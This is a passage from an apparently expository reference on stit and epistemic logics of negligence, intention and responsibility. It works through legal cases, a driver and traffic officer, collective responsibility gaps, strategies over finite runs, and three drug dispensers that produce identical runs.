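The same device repairs the formula for knowledge, which failed in Kim's case because of a single unlikely history. If "practically certain" means a probability of at least 95%, then Pₐ(q) ≥ 0.95 can be true of her. A court cannot determine these thresholds by logic alone.

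Rosa knows that the cleaner is often still inside, so she thinks there is a substantial chance of locking him in. Neil and Stella think there is almost none. Probability therefore separates recklessness from the two milder cases, but it doesn't separate Neil from Stella, who have the same beliefs and the same doxastic duty even though only Neil was careless.

The anaesthetist has a careless counterpart in *Adomako*, the landmark English case on manslaughter by gross negligence, which Greenberg (2024) discusses in *Could've known better*. An oxygen tube came loose during an operation. An alarm sounded on the blood pressure monitor, and for several minutes the anaesthetist, Adomako, tried to work out what was wrong without checking whether the tube was still connected. The patient died. One expert testified that a competent anaesthetist should have recognised the signs within 15 seconds.

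Suppose Adomako thought a loose tube so unlikely that checking it seemed a waste of time. Then he did what he ought to have done, given his beliefs, just as the woman with the chart did. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call her belief justified, but the formula doesn't require justification, so it also excuses anyone who acts sensibly on careless beliefs.

### Three formulas for "should have known"

A first formula compares the agent with a reasonable agent, ρ, who has the same evidence:

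[a]d ∧ Pₐ([a]d) < t ∧ Pᵨ([a]d) ≥ t.

The agent caused the death and gave it a low probability, but ρ, the model's second probability function over the same indices, assigns it a substantial one. This is close to the law as Greenberg describes it, where negligence requires no state of mind, only a failure to take the precautions a reasonable person would have taken.

A second formula looks for an earlier inquiry that the agent failed to make. Let e stand for "the patient has eaten", and let Kʷe abbreviate Kₐe ∨ Kₐ¬e, so that the agent knows *whether* he has eaten. In Broersen's logic, where effects appear at the next moment, the formula is

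◇[a]Kʷe ∧ ¬[a]Kʷe.

The agent could have made sure they knew, but did not. Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, explains why this omission is a better target than the ignorance. Following H. L. A. Hart, he considers a workman mending a roof who throws slates into a busy street without looking. Looking and asking can be duties because they are actions, whereas seeing that somebody is below and realising that there is a danger are not.

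An inquiry can shrink what *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) calls the *ex ante information set*, which contains every index at every moment that the agent cannot rule out before choosing. At closing time, Neil's set contains all six indices of the warehouse case. If he had looked through the door, it would have contained only the four at which the cleaner is inside.

A third formula makes knowledge itself the duty. With Broersen's violation constant it is

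□(¬[a]Kʷe → [a]V),

so that any action that leaves the agent not knowing whether e is a breach. The "whether" avoids Åqvist's puzzle, since a guard can know whether there is a fire without there being one. If St. Gibson's has this duty towards its patients at all times, switching off the monitors is a breach even though it removes the knowledge-based duty to treat them.

To compare the formulas, suppose that professionals have the third duty at work and neighbours do not have it towards each other. "Yes" means the agent is negligent under the formula.

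| Agent | Reasonable agent | Omitted inquiry | Duty to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma, whom nobody told | no | yes | no |
| Anaesthetist with the faulty chart | no | yes | yes |
| Adomako | yes | yes | yes |
| Hospital with its monitors off | no | yes | yes |
| Neil, who never thought of the cleaner | yes | yes | yes |
| Stella, who searched | no | yes | yes |

The reasonable-agent formula gets every row right except the hospital's. A reasonable agent without monitors would not have suspected Mary's heart attack at that moment either, so the formula excuses the hospital for ignorance it caused by destroying its own evidence. The omitted-inquiry formula counts everyone as negligent, since Uma could have knocked on Sam's door and Stella could have looked behind every pallet. The duty to know amounts to strict liability for ignorance. Only a true belief can be knowledge, so the anaesthetist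 breaches the duty however carefully she reads the chart.

The omitted-inquiry formula needs a limit on which inquiries people have to make, and expected values provide one. Suppose the anaesthetist could ask the patient's wife, who knows when he last ate. The anaesthetist would then give the anaesthetic only if he had fasted, so with the 80% chart the expected value of asking first is 0.8. With a death valued at −10, her best choice without asking is to withhold the anaesthetic, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.8. With the 99% chart, asking raises the expected value from 0.89 to 0.99, so it is worth only 0.1, and in an emergency the expected harm from the delay may be greater than that.

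The probabilities in this calculation have to be those of the reasonable agent ρ. Neil's own probabilities would excuse him again, because he sees no reason to look into a room he takes to be empty. The best candidate therefore combines the first two formulas: the agent omitted an inquiry that, by ρ's probabilities, it ought to have made. By this definition Neil, Adomako and the hospital are negligent, the hospital because of its earlier decision to switch off the monitors. Uma and Stella are not negligent, and neither is the anaesthetist if her chart was reliable enough or her time short enough.

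*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a numerical version of this test for companies. Each procedure a company has for finding out a fact, such as searching its records with a language model and checking the result, gets a score between 0 and 1. The score falls as the procedure's cost and error rate rise. The company has *actual* knowledge if it ran a procedure with a high enough score. It has *constructive* knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as having known, if such a procedure was available, even if nobody ran it.

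One of the paper's examples is a maker of medical devices whose monitoring system reports a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level. If the company ignores the report, it is reckless and not merely negligent, because it now actually knows of the likely defect. The definition counts procedures as available if they are within the company's existing systems, but in another example a bank is at fault for not building a fraud detector that it could have built. The definition must be read in this wider way for a hospital that never bought monitors to be at fault, as it should be.

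Of the three formulas, the duty to know has the longest history in logic. Åqvist's puzzle dates from the 1960s, and Pacuit and colleagues point to a 2003 paper by Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot as a more recent treatment of what agents ought to know. The omitted inquiry can be written in Broersen's language, for which he proved completeness, but he put negligence under his formulas for strict liability instead. None of the stit logics described so far has an operator for the reasonable agent. The scores for companies are a method of measurement, not a logic, so they have no axioms to prove anything from. Adding ρ's probability function to the doxastic logic would be simple, but justifying a particular choice of ρ would be hard, especially when the agent is a machine.

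### Whether negligence is ignorance at all

All these formulas assume that a negligent agent lacks some knowledge. Trofimov (2022), in *Negligence is not ignorance*, denies this. Her example is a surgeon who gives a transfusion without checking the patient's blood type, which was in an easily accessible record. The surgeon has known since her training that she must check, but she failed to bring this to mind. If a colleague had asked, "Shouldn't you check first?", she would have answered "Yes, of course" at once.

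Trofimov is responding to an argument by the philosophers Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy. They hold that people are to blame for a wrong done in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, and that they are to blame for the ignorance only if it results from an earlier wrong. If they committed the earlier wrong in ignorance too, the same test applies to it, and so on back to a wrong that somebody committed fully aware that it was wrong. Most careless acts have no such origin, so on this view surgeons who forget are hardly ever to blame. Trofimov replies that this regress never starts, because the surgeon was not ignorant. She had reasonable access to the fact that she ought to check, and it is fair to expect people to use what they know.

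If Trofimov is right, an S5 model of the surgeon cannot represent her as having simply forgotten to check the blood type. Let b stand for "she checks the blood type". She knows that she ought to check, so Kₐ⊙b is true. If she also knows that she is not checking, she knowingly breaches a known duty, which makes her case like Kim's. If she does not know that she is not checking, then by the third S5 principle she knows that she does not know whether she is checking, and she operates anyway, which makes her case like Rosa's. A faithful model would need a separate operator for what the agent has in mind at the moment, as distinct from what the agent knows.

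Greenberg raises a different objection to the sceptics. Much of the appeal of their case comes from the thought that nobody could have taken precautions against a risk he was unaware of. Greenberg points out that this can mean two things, which stit logic can distinguish. Let p stand for "Adomako reconnects the tube" and u for "he stays unaware that it is loose". The true reading is ¬◇(p ∧ u), which means that no history open to him is one on which he reconnects the tube while remaining unaware. The reading that would excuse him is u → ¬◇p, which means that if he stays unaware, then reconnecting it was never open to him. This is false, because on another history through the same moment he checks the connections, notices the loose tube and reconnects it. At the moment of the alarm he could not *knowingly* have reconnected a tube he believed to be in place, but he could knowingly have checked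 it. The omitted-inquiry formula describes that check.

Clarke describes a case in which even this formula gives no basis for blame. He promises his wife to buy milk on the way home, starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop. No earlier omission explains the lapse, since it would be obsessive to set an alarm for such an errand or to ask himself every evening whether he has forgotten something. He still thinks that his wife could fairly blame him. He proposes that people are to blame for an omission they were unaware of if they were free to act and their unawareness fell below a standard that applies to them, *given their own abilities and situation*. His own unawareness fell below that standard because he normally remembers such things and nothing on the road distracted him.

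This condition changes what ρ should be. If ρ is an average person, a man with a failing memory is negligent whenever he forgets what most people would remember. If ρ is the agent himself on an ordinary day, he is excused. Under this second standard, a specialist may also be at fault for missing what the average doctor would miss. The two standards differ in the formula only in the probability function assigned to ρ, and the proofs are the same for both.

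## The driver and the traffic officer: acts, omissions and levels of blame

None of the formulas so far can express purpose, the highest grade of fault. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* adds an operator for intention and begins with a murder trial in Texas. A driver ran over a traffic officer who was holding up a stop sign while schoolchildren crossed the road. The officer died and some of the children were badly hurt. The prosecution wants the death penalty, so the judge must determine exactly what the driver is responsible for.

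Suppose the driver, agent *a*, can either brake or drive on. At moment m₁ the officer is on the crossing. If she drives on, he dies (h₁), and if she brakes, he lives (h₂). At m₂ the crossing is empty, and she can again drive on (h₃) or brake (h₄). Let k stand for "the officer dies under her car". The actual index is m₁/h₁ in all three versions of the case. In the first, the sun is in her eyes, and she does not see the officer and cannot tell m₁ from m₂. In the second, she sees him and does not brake. In the third, she sees him and aims at him.

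### Six formulas

Broersen drew three categories of responsibility from his work on *mens rea*. An agent is *causally* responsible for what it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it does so knowingly and intentionally. Ramírez Abarca gives each category an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions, in which the agent lets something happen that it could have prevented. Iₐφ means that the agent intends φ.

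| Responsibility for k | Formula | Did not see him | Saw him, did not brake | Aimed at him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | [a]k ∧ ◇[a]¬k | yes | yes | yes |
| Causal, passive | k ∧ ◇[a]¬k | yes | yes | yes |
| Informational, active | Kₐ[a]k ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬k | no | yes | yes |
| Informational, passive | k ∧ Kₐ¬[a]¬k ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬k | no | yes | yes |
| Motivational, active | Kₐ[a]k ∧ Iₐ[a]k ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬k | no | no | yes |
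| Motivational, passive | k ∧ Kₐ¬[a]¬k ∧ Iₐ¬[a]¬k ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬k | no | no | yes |

Every formula ends with a condition about what else the agent could have done. This comes from the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. (Harry Frankfurt, whose statement of the principle everyone quotes, was arguing against it.)

If the driver did not see the officer, her information set is {m₁/h₁, m₂/h₃}. Nobody dies at m₂/h₃, so she does not know that she is killing anyone. She also does not know that she is failing to prevent a death, because driving on is safe when the crossing is empty. Both informational formulas are therefore false.

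The active and passive rows agree in this table because driving on is certain to kill the officer. If the car might have missed him, there is another history h₅ through m₁, and driving on no longer ensures k. All the active formulas are then false for all three drivers, while the passive verdicts stay the same. In most real collisions the car might have missed, so we usually have to rely on the passive formulas to tell the drivers apart, even though people wouldn't normally call running a man over an omission.

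### Intention as a family of sets

The formulas for intention use the agent's *ex ante* information set, which is {m₁/h₁, m₁/h₂} for a driver who sees the officer. The model assigns her a family of subsets of this set, and each non-empty subset in the family is one of her intentions. She intends φ if φ is true throughout at least one of these intentions. The driver who aims has the intention {m₁/h₁}. Since [a]k is true at m₁/h₁, Iₐ[a]k is true.

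The family has to be a *topology*. This means that it contains the empty set and the whole information set, the union of any of its members, and the overlap of any two. Mathematicians call the members *open sets*. Ramírez Abarca chose this structure because he thinks that unions and overlaps of intentions are also intentions. He adds two conditions:

- Any two non-empty open sets overlap, so nobody can intend both φ and ¬φ. The driver who aims cannot also intend to brake, because {m₁/h₁} and {m₁/h₂} have no index in common.
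- The family is the same throughout the *ex ante* information set, so agents always know what they intend. The driver who aims therefore has the same intention at m₁/h₂, where she brakes after all.

The truth clause in the 2023 paper omits the word "non-empty". Read literally, the clause implies that every agent intends everything, since the empty set is open and every formula is true throughout it. The thesis chapter on intention has the correct clause.

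An intention can contain only moments other than the actual one. The driver who does not see the officer intends to drive over an empty crossing, so her intention is {m₂/h₃}, where k is false. Similarly, the anaesthetist with the faulty chart intends that her patient be ready for surgery, although he has eaten and will die.

The driver who sees the officer and does not brake is harder to model. The table assumes that she has no intention about braking either way, so her only non-empty open set is the whole information set. In Ramírez Abarca's example of such a driver, a terrorist in her car threatens to shoot her family if she stops, and she knowingly drives on. Ramírez Abarca says she does not intend to drive on, but it seems more natural to say that she does, in order to protect her family.

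A driver who is merely late for work certainly intends to drive on. Then {m₁/h₁} is one of her open sets, so she intends the officer's death as well, and the formulas put her in the same column as the driver who aims. The general principle is

(Iₐφ ∧ □Kₐ(φ → ψ)) → Iₐψ,

which means that agents intend all the consequences they foresee whatever they choose. Philosophers call this the side-effect problem. Ramírez Abarca accepts the principle for ideal reasoners, but also offers a narrower notion, deliberative intention, which leaves out whatever the agent already knew to be inevitable. This does not help the late driver, because the death was not inevitable until she chose to drive on.

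If the car might have missed, the two drivers have different intentions. The late driver's intention can be {m₁/h₅}, where the officer survives, while the intention of the driver who aims is {m₁/h₁}. So Iₐk is true only of the driver who aims, but it does not appear in any of the six formulas. The passive motivational formula instead contains Iₐ¬[a]¬k, which is true of both drivers because both intend to drive on and driving on does not prevent the death. The Model Penal Code separates them, since only the driver who aims has the death as her conscious object. Kim, who locked the cold store to catch her bus, and Paul, who locked it out of spite, differ in the same way. Adding Iₐk to the passive formula would separate both pairs.

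### Four levels of blame

Responsibility leads to blame when the agent ought to have done otherwise. Ramírez Abarca grades blame by which of the two oughts, objective or subjective, the agent breached. The examples in this table concern a duty to brake.

| Level | Objective ought | Subjective ought | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | She sees the officer. |
| 2 | no | yes | In fog, she cannot tell whether the crossing is empty. It is, and braking would have cost nothing. |
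| 3 | yes | no | She does not see the officer, and braking at an empty crossing would have cost her time. |
| 4 | no | no | She is on a private track where nothing depends on whether she brakes. |

Within a level, blame is low if the agent is only causally responsible, middle if the agent is also informationally responsible, and high if the agent is motivationally responsible too. The driver who aims at the officer and the driver who sees the officer and does not brake are both at level 1, but the first has high blame and the second has middle blame. Praise has the same structure. Someone who means to speed through the crossing but hits the brake by mistake does what she ought to do, but earns only low praise.

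Level 2 ranks above level 3 because agents always know their subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. The driver in the fog can say that driving on turned out to be harmless, but she had no way of knowing it would be.

The levels rank only cases that are otherwise alike, so low blame at level 1 need not be worse than high blame at level 2. Some comparisons are unclear even within a level. For example, it is not obvious whether someone deserves more blame for aiming at an officer she might have missed (high passive blame) or for killing him with certainty while under threat (middle active blame). Ramírez Abarca raises this problem with a gambling example and leaves it open.

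The boundary between levels 1 and 3 also depends on small disadvantages. If braking at an empty crossing had no disadvantage, braking would dominate driving on, and the driver who does not see the officer would move up to level 1. Small disadvantages also matter in another of Ramírez Abarca's examples, where a terrorist has secretly swapped the functions of the brake and accelerator pedals. The driver presses what she takes to be the brake, and the car speeds up. Ramírez Abarca puts her at level 1 with low blame. This requires a subjective duty to stop, so there must be some way she could knowingly have stopped, and he suggests the handbrake. But if using the handbrake is even slightly worse than using a working pedal, for instance because the car skids, the handbrake no longer dominates the pedal. She then has no subjective duty to stop and drops to level 3.

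*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) had also included the doxastic ought, which gives eight combinations instead of four. In that version, a driver who thought somebody was quite likely to be on the crossing can be more to blame than one who had every reason to think it empty.

### Leniency on blameworthy agents

Now suppose the road is icy. The driver aims at the officer and is certain to kill him if she drives on, but if she brakes, the car may slide into him anyway. No choice of hers guarantees that he lives, so ◇[a]¬k is false. All six formulas are therefore false, and she is not even causally responsible for killing him.

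Ramírez Abarca calls this policy "leniency on blameworthy agents" and admits that some will find it too lenient. His example is a gambler in Ada's position, in the case where refraining pays nothing. If she refuses to bet, she knowingly fails to win. But she had no bet she knew would win, so by the formula she is not informationally responsible.

One of the weaker conditions he lists as alternatives, ◇Kₐ¬[a]k, requires only that she could have done something she knew would not guarantee the death. Braking on ice meets this condition, so Kₐ[a]k ∧ ◇Kₐ¬[a]k is correct for the driver who aims. He uses the stricter condition mainly because it makes active responsibility imply passive responsibility, which keeps the grading simple. But any condition shared by the two forms has that effect, so this isn't a good reason to acquit her.

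The 2022 version shows why some such condition is necessary. Its formula for passive causal responsibility was φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ. The second half follows from the first, so the formula makes everyone responsible for everything that happens, including the children on the crossing for the officer's death. Its formula for active motivational responsibility was just Iₐ[a]φ, which is true of a driver who intends to run the officer over but then brakes. The 2023 formulas avoid both results.

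### What is proved

The 2023 paper gives axioms for the whole logic and proves them sound, so everything they imply is true in all the models. It is not known whether they are complete. As with the logic of the two oughts, Ramírez Abarca could prove completeness only for the two-value models, without the axiom that keeps the oughts from clashing. In these models a driver may objectively have to brake but subjectively have to drive on, which makes the levels of blame hard to interpret.

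The smaller logic, which covers agency, knowledge and intention but not obligation, has a complete set of axioms. The paper leaves to future work whether the full logic is decidable and how hard it is to check whether a formula can be true.

### Knowing how to prevent it

*Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) compares two tests of responsibility. Under the *counterfactual* test, an agent is responsible for an outcome φ if φ happened and the agent had an action it knew would prevent it. Under the *seeing-to-it* test, the agent is responsible if it knew its action would ensure φ and did not already know that φ was unavoidable.

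They illustrate the difference with executions. A lone marksman is responsible under both tests. In a firing squad with live ammunition, each member knows that his shot will kill, so each sees to it that the victim dies. But none could have prevented the death alone, so none is counterfactually responsible. If some rifles contain blanks and nobody knows which, no member is responsible under either test.

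An agent's knowledge can also reverse the verdicts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If company A cannot rule out that the threshold is 120, it does not know that its own dumping is enough to kill the fish, but it knows that they would live if it dumped nothing, so it is only counterfactually responsible. If it instead cannot rule out a threshold of 50, it knows that its dumping kills the fish, but for all it knows company B's 60 kilograms would kill them anyway, so it is responsible only for seeing to it that the fish die.

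Agents in these games always know which action they are taking, so the tests translate easily into stit logic. Counterfactual responsibility is φ ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬φ, and seeing-to-it responsibility is Kₐ[a]φ ∧ ¬Kₐ□φ, which is one of Broersen's two definitions of a voluntary act. Ramírez Abarca's active informational responsibility is therefore equivalent to meeting both tests. His passive form adds to the counterfactual test the condition Kₐ¬[a]¬φ, which means that the agent knows it is not preventing the outcome.

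| Driver | Informational (active) | Counterfactual | Seeing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the officer | no | **yes** | no |
| Saw him and did not brake | yes | yes | yes |
| Aimed at him | yes | yes | yes |
| Aimed at him on ice | no | no | **yes** |
| Pressed the swapped brake pedal | no | **yes** | no |

Under the counterfactual test, the driver who did not see the officer is responsible, because she could have braked and knew that braking is safe whether or not anyone is on the crossing. The driver with the swapped pedals is also responsible, because she could have used the handbrake. The anaesthetist would be responsible for her patient's death, because she could have withheld the anaesthetic. The test requires that agents knew how to avoid the harm, but not that they had any reason to expect it. For a court deciding on *mens rea*, this is close to strict liability, with an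 excuse only for people who did not know how to comply.

The test works better for the subjective ought. Agents can knowingly fulfil their subjective duties, so anyone who fails in one is counterfactually responsible for the failure. But someone can be counterfactually responsible without failing in a subjective duty, as the anaesthetist was, since she had no subjective duty to withhold the drug.

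On ice, the counterfactual test is wrong in the same way as Ramírez Abarca's formulas, and the driver who aims is guilty only under the seeing-to-it test. If the law requires knowledge but not a guaranteed alternative, seeing-to-it is the only test in the table that gives the right verdict on all five drivers, but it fails if the car might have missed.

Naumov and Tao prove that the counterfactual test can be defined in terms of the seeing-to-it test. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ exactly when φ is true and the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that ¬φ. They also prove that the seeing-to-it test cannot be defined in terms of the counterfactual test, by comparing two games with one player and three actions. In both games, one action guarantees an outcome p and another leaves it to chance. The third action guarantees p in one game and leaves it to chance in the other.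 When the player takes the third action and p happens, every formula built from knowledge and counterfactual responsibility has the same truth value in both games, but the player sees to it that p in only one of them. Naumov and Tao also give a complete set of axioms for seeing-to-it responsibility together with *ex ante* knowledge.

### When nobody is responsible

A group decision can leave no member responsible under the counterfactual test, as with the firing squad. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study when this can happen. They represent a decision procedure as a tree in which every path ends in "Yes" or "No". An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point on the path taken, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result.

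The first example is the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The President must order the launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped them. But the procedure has a *responsibility gap*. If the President orders no retaliation after a nuclear attack, nobody is responsible, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

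When everyone can see everything that has happened so far, a procedure has no gap exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every path through the tree passes a point at which one agent could have forced either result. For example, a dean who may decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three remains responsible for whatever the committee decides, although no member of the committee is. The theorem assumes only two possible results. With three, one agent may be able to block each result without being able to force any, so a procedure can have no gap even though it has no dictator.

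When agents have limited information, they must also know a strategy that would have prevented the result. Naumov and Tao show that the obvious definition of this, which requires the strategy to prescribe the same action at all points the agent cannot tell apart, fails for an agent who forgets. In their example, the agent can choose an action that will leave her confused about where she is in the tree. At the point she then reaches, every action leads either to "Yes" or to a point where she again knows how to get "Yes", so before becoming confused she knows how to get "Yes". But she cannot tell the point where she is confused from another where the same actions lead elsewhere, and no single action works at both. Under the obvious definition, she therefore did not know how.

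A driver can be in the same position. Suppose in the morning she can take either a car that stops by itself at crossings or an old one whose brakes have failed, and by the time she reaches the school she has forgotten which she took. No pedal would save the officer whichever car she is in, so by the obvious definition she never knew how to save him. But in the morning she knew that taking the self-braking car would keep him safe, whatever she did later, so if she took the old car, she is surely responsible.

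The repaired definition adds a clause under which an agent also counts as able to get a result at a point where *every* available action leads towards it, even if she does not know she is there. The clause is unnecessary for agents with perfect memory, but Naumov and Tao want to cover procedures that require people to forget, such as a trial in which the judge tells the jury to disregard some evidence.

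Under the repaired definition, a procedure has no gaps if, on every path, some agent knew how to force either result. The reverse is false. A procedure without gaps must have a point on each path where some agent knew how to force one result and had a strategy for the other, but the agent may not have known that second strategy. Meeting this weaker condition doesn't guarantee that a procedure has no gaps. Suppose Alice holds two straws, and Bob wins a council seat if he draws the right one but may also give up the seat to her. Bob knows how to lose, and one of the straws would win him the seat, but he doesn't know which. If he draws the wrong one, nobody could knowingly have prevented his loss, so the procedure has a gap.

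### Responsibility over whole runs

The driver makes one choice, but a robot may follow a strategy all day. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes outcomes in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for runs that end. Responsibility for an outcome also depends on which other strategies the agent could have followed and how the environment would have responded.

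An agent is *passively* responsible for an outcome if another strategy would have avoided it, given the same behaviour of the environment. It is *actively* responsible if its strategy guarantees an outcome that was avoidable. In one example, a robot must ensure that a plant gets water exactly once a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and in the evening it rains. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, because doing nothing would have met the requirement. But it has an excuse, since doing nothing would have failed on a dry day.

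De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define *inexcusable* passive responsibility. It requires an alternative strategy that would have avoided the outcome and does at least as well as the actual strategy against every behaviour of the environment that the agent must allow for. An agent can always rule out this responsibility in advance by choosing a *best-effort* strategy, one that no other strategy dominates, because such strategies always exist. Ruling out ordinary passive responsibility requires a strategy that dominates or equals every other, and such a strategy may not exist.

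An algorithm can check a strategy for inexcusable responsibility in time that is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formulas for the outcome and the environment, but polynomial in the size of the strategy. For active and ordinary passive responsibility, the problem is only PSPACE-complete in the length of the outcome formula. After the event, observers have a record of moves but don't know the environment's strategy. They may hold the agent responsible if at least one environment strategy that fits the record would make the agent responsible.

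On ice, this test correctly classes the driver who aims at the officer as inexcusably responsible, because braking might have saved him and could not have made things worse for him. But it classes the driver who did not see him the same way, because braking at every crossing is the best way to avoid killing anyone. The definition covers only one outcome and leaves out whatever else she had reason to care about.

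Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, rank runs by several values in order of priority. An accuser points to a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, and the agent is *liable* only if that strategy would also have done at least as well overall, whatever the other agents did. To hold an agent responsible for several failures together, the accuser must point to a single strategy that would have avoided them all. A cleaning robot that had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and did neither, is responsible for each failure separately but not for both together.

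Suppose the driver values the officer's life first and punctuality second. If she did not see him, she is no longer liable, because braking at an empty crossing would only have made her late. If she saw him on a dry road, she is liable. But if she aimed at him on ice, she is not liable, because the car might have slid into him anyway, and braking would then have made her late as well.

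## Three drug dispensers with the same runs: what the system model must contain

Every verdict on the driver depended on facts that a camera at the crossing would not record, such as what she could see and whether she could have braked. To apply the formulas to a machine, the model of the machine has to include such facts. Comparing systems that behave identically but deserve different verdicts helps show which facts the model needs. This section compares three such drug dispensers, an example devised for this reference.

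A dispenser gives each patient either drug A or drug B. Some patients are allergic to A, and every allergic patient who gets A has a reaction. An auditor tests each patient's blood and logs whether the patient is allergic (s), whether the patient gets A (g) and whether a reaction follows (r). The tree of possible runs splits early into moment m₁, where the patient is allergic, and moment m₂, where the patient is not. The dispenser can give A or B at either moment, so there are four possible runs.

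| Index | Allergic (s) | Drug | Reaction (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁/h₁ | yes | A | yes |
| m₁/h₂ | yes | B | no |
| m₂/h₃ | no | A | no |
| m₂/h₄ | no | B | no |

The machines differ only on the inside:

- The *reader* looks up the patient's allergy record, which is always correct. Its controller can then pick either drug. It ignores the record and gives A to half of its patients, allergic or not.
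- The *blind machine* has the same controller but no access to the records.
- The *lottery machine* looks up the record, but its controller can only open a hatch. A spinning cartridge, which the controller cannot influence, drops A or B at random.

All three produce the same four runs, and even the frequencies match.

### The run that ends in a reaction

At m₁/h₁ an allergic patient gets A. Agent *a* is the controller.

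| Machine | Choice cell at m₁/h₁ | Information set | [a]r | Kₐ[a]r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | {h₁} | {m₁/h₁} | true | true |
| Blind machine | {h₁} | {m₁/h₁, m₂/h₃} | true | false |
| Lottery machine | {h₁, h₂} | {m₁/h₁, m₁/h₂} | false | false |

The reader knowingly causes the reaction, which meets Broersen's condition for a knowing violation. The blind machine causes it unknowingly, because for all it knows the patient tolerates A. The lottery machine knows that the patient is allergic, but the reaction is not its act, because opening the hatch could also have released B. It also had no other action available, much like Broersen's falling man. Any fault would lie with whoever bought a dispenser with a random cartridge.

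The verdict on the lottery machine depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary. If the cartridge counts as part of the agent, the agent's cells at m₁ are {h₁} and {h₂}, and the reaction becomes the agent's own act. The reader's cells also depend on a modelling decision. If its controller runs a fixed program on fixed inputs, only one output is possible, and the reaction is settled before the controller selects a drug. To treat both drugs as open, the modeller has to consider what the controller's hardware allows and ignore what its present program will do. The logic takes the cells as given, so it cannot settle either question.

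### Why no trace formula separates the machines

Formulas of linear temporal logic consist of letters such as s, g and r joined by "not", "and", X and U ("until"). Every such formula has the same truth value at every moment of a given run, whichever machine produced the run. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula:

1. The truth value of a letter is an entry in the log, and the three logs agree.
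2. The values of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ follow from the values of φ and ψ at the same moment of the same run.
3. The value of Xφ is the value of φ one step later on the same run.
4. The value of φ U ψ follows from the values of φ and ψ at the present and later moments of the same run.

No step refers to another run, an agent or what an agent can observe, so agreement on the letters implies agreement on all formulas. By the usual convention, a system satisfies a trace formula if all its runs do. The three machines have the same set of runs, so they satisfy the same trace formulas. For example, "No allergic patient ever gets A" fails for all three because of h₁.

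Comparing runs with each other does not distinguish the three machines, because merging runs for as long as they agree produces the same tree for each. □ and ◇ can be evaluated on this tree alone, so □r is false at m₁ for every machine. Full computation tree logic (CTL*), which adds such quantifiers over runs to linear temporal logic, cannot distinguish the machines either. Statistics also cannot distinguish them, because the reader makes no use of what it reads.

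### What to add to the runs

The reader and the lottery machine both know that the patient is allergic, but they differ in whose choice separates h₁ from h₂, so the model must assign each branching to an agent. Concurrent game structures, which researchers on multi-agent systems already use, do this by recording every agent's action at each step. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) interprets stit formulas on them. Two runs are *choice-equivalent* for an agent if they start in the same state and the agent takes the same first action on both. [a]φ is true on a run if φ is true on every run choice-equivalent to it for *a*. In the reader's log, the controller's action on h₁ would be "A". In the lottery machine's log, the controller's action would be "open the hatch" on both h₁ and h₂, and the "A" on h₁ would be in the cartridge's column. Boudou and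 Lorini proved that a formula is satisfiable in a slightly generalised version of these structures exactly when it is satisfiable in branching-time models with discrete time.

The extra columns do not turn [a]r into a trace formula, because its truth on h₁ still depends on whether h₂ is possible.

The reader and the blind machine have the same cells but observe different things. The simplest way to record this is to give each controller a local history, as Pacuit and colleagues do for Uma. This history contains the log columns the controller can read and, at the moment of choice, its own action. The blind machine cannot read the allergy column, so it cannot distinguish h₁ from h₃ whenever it gives A.

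The system model needs a third addition to represent obligation. Suppose two hospitals each install a reader. In the first, a reaction is life-threatening and B works moderately well. In the second, a reaction is a mild rash and B hardly works.

| Patient | First hospital: A | First hospital: B | Second hospital: A | Second hospital: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic | −90 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Not allergic | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

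The two hospitals have the same runs, cells and information, but at m₁ the reader objectively ought to give B in the first and A in the second. Without a ranking, ⊙¬g has no truth value.

Instead of a ranking, Rong and Ding give each agent a list of permitted actions, and Oₐφ is true if φ holds on every history in every action permitted to *a*. Each list must contain at least one action and be the same on every history through a moment. The lottery machine has only one action, so that action has to be permitted. Oₐ¬r is therefore false, and the machine cannot have a duty to avoid the reaction. With Broersen's violation constant, it could have that duty and would breach it whatever it did. Because the lists are separate, a nurse can have a duty to check the drug when the machine has none. Rong and Ding concede that they do not explain why some actions are permitted and others are not, or how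 norms persist over time.

The model must also contain probabilities to determine what a machine doxastically ought to do. Suppose the first hospital installs a blind machine. If 1% of its patients are allergic, giving A has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, against 5 for B. If 10% are allergic, the expected value of A is 0. The machine doxastically ought to give A in the first case and B in the second, although the same four runs are possible in both.

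| Added to the single run | Formula that needs it | Truth at m₁/h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r | true for all three |
| The other possible runs | □r | false for all three |
| Whose choice separates the runs | [a]r | true for the reader and the blind machine |
| What each agent can tell apart | Kₐ[a]r | true for the reader only |
| A ranking of outcomes, or a list of permitted actions | ⊙¬g, or Oₐ¬g | depends on the hospital |
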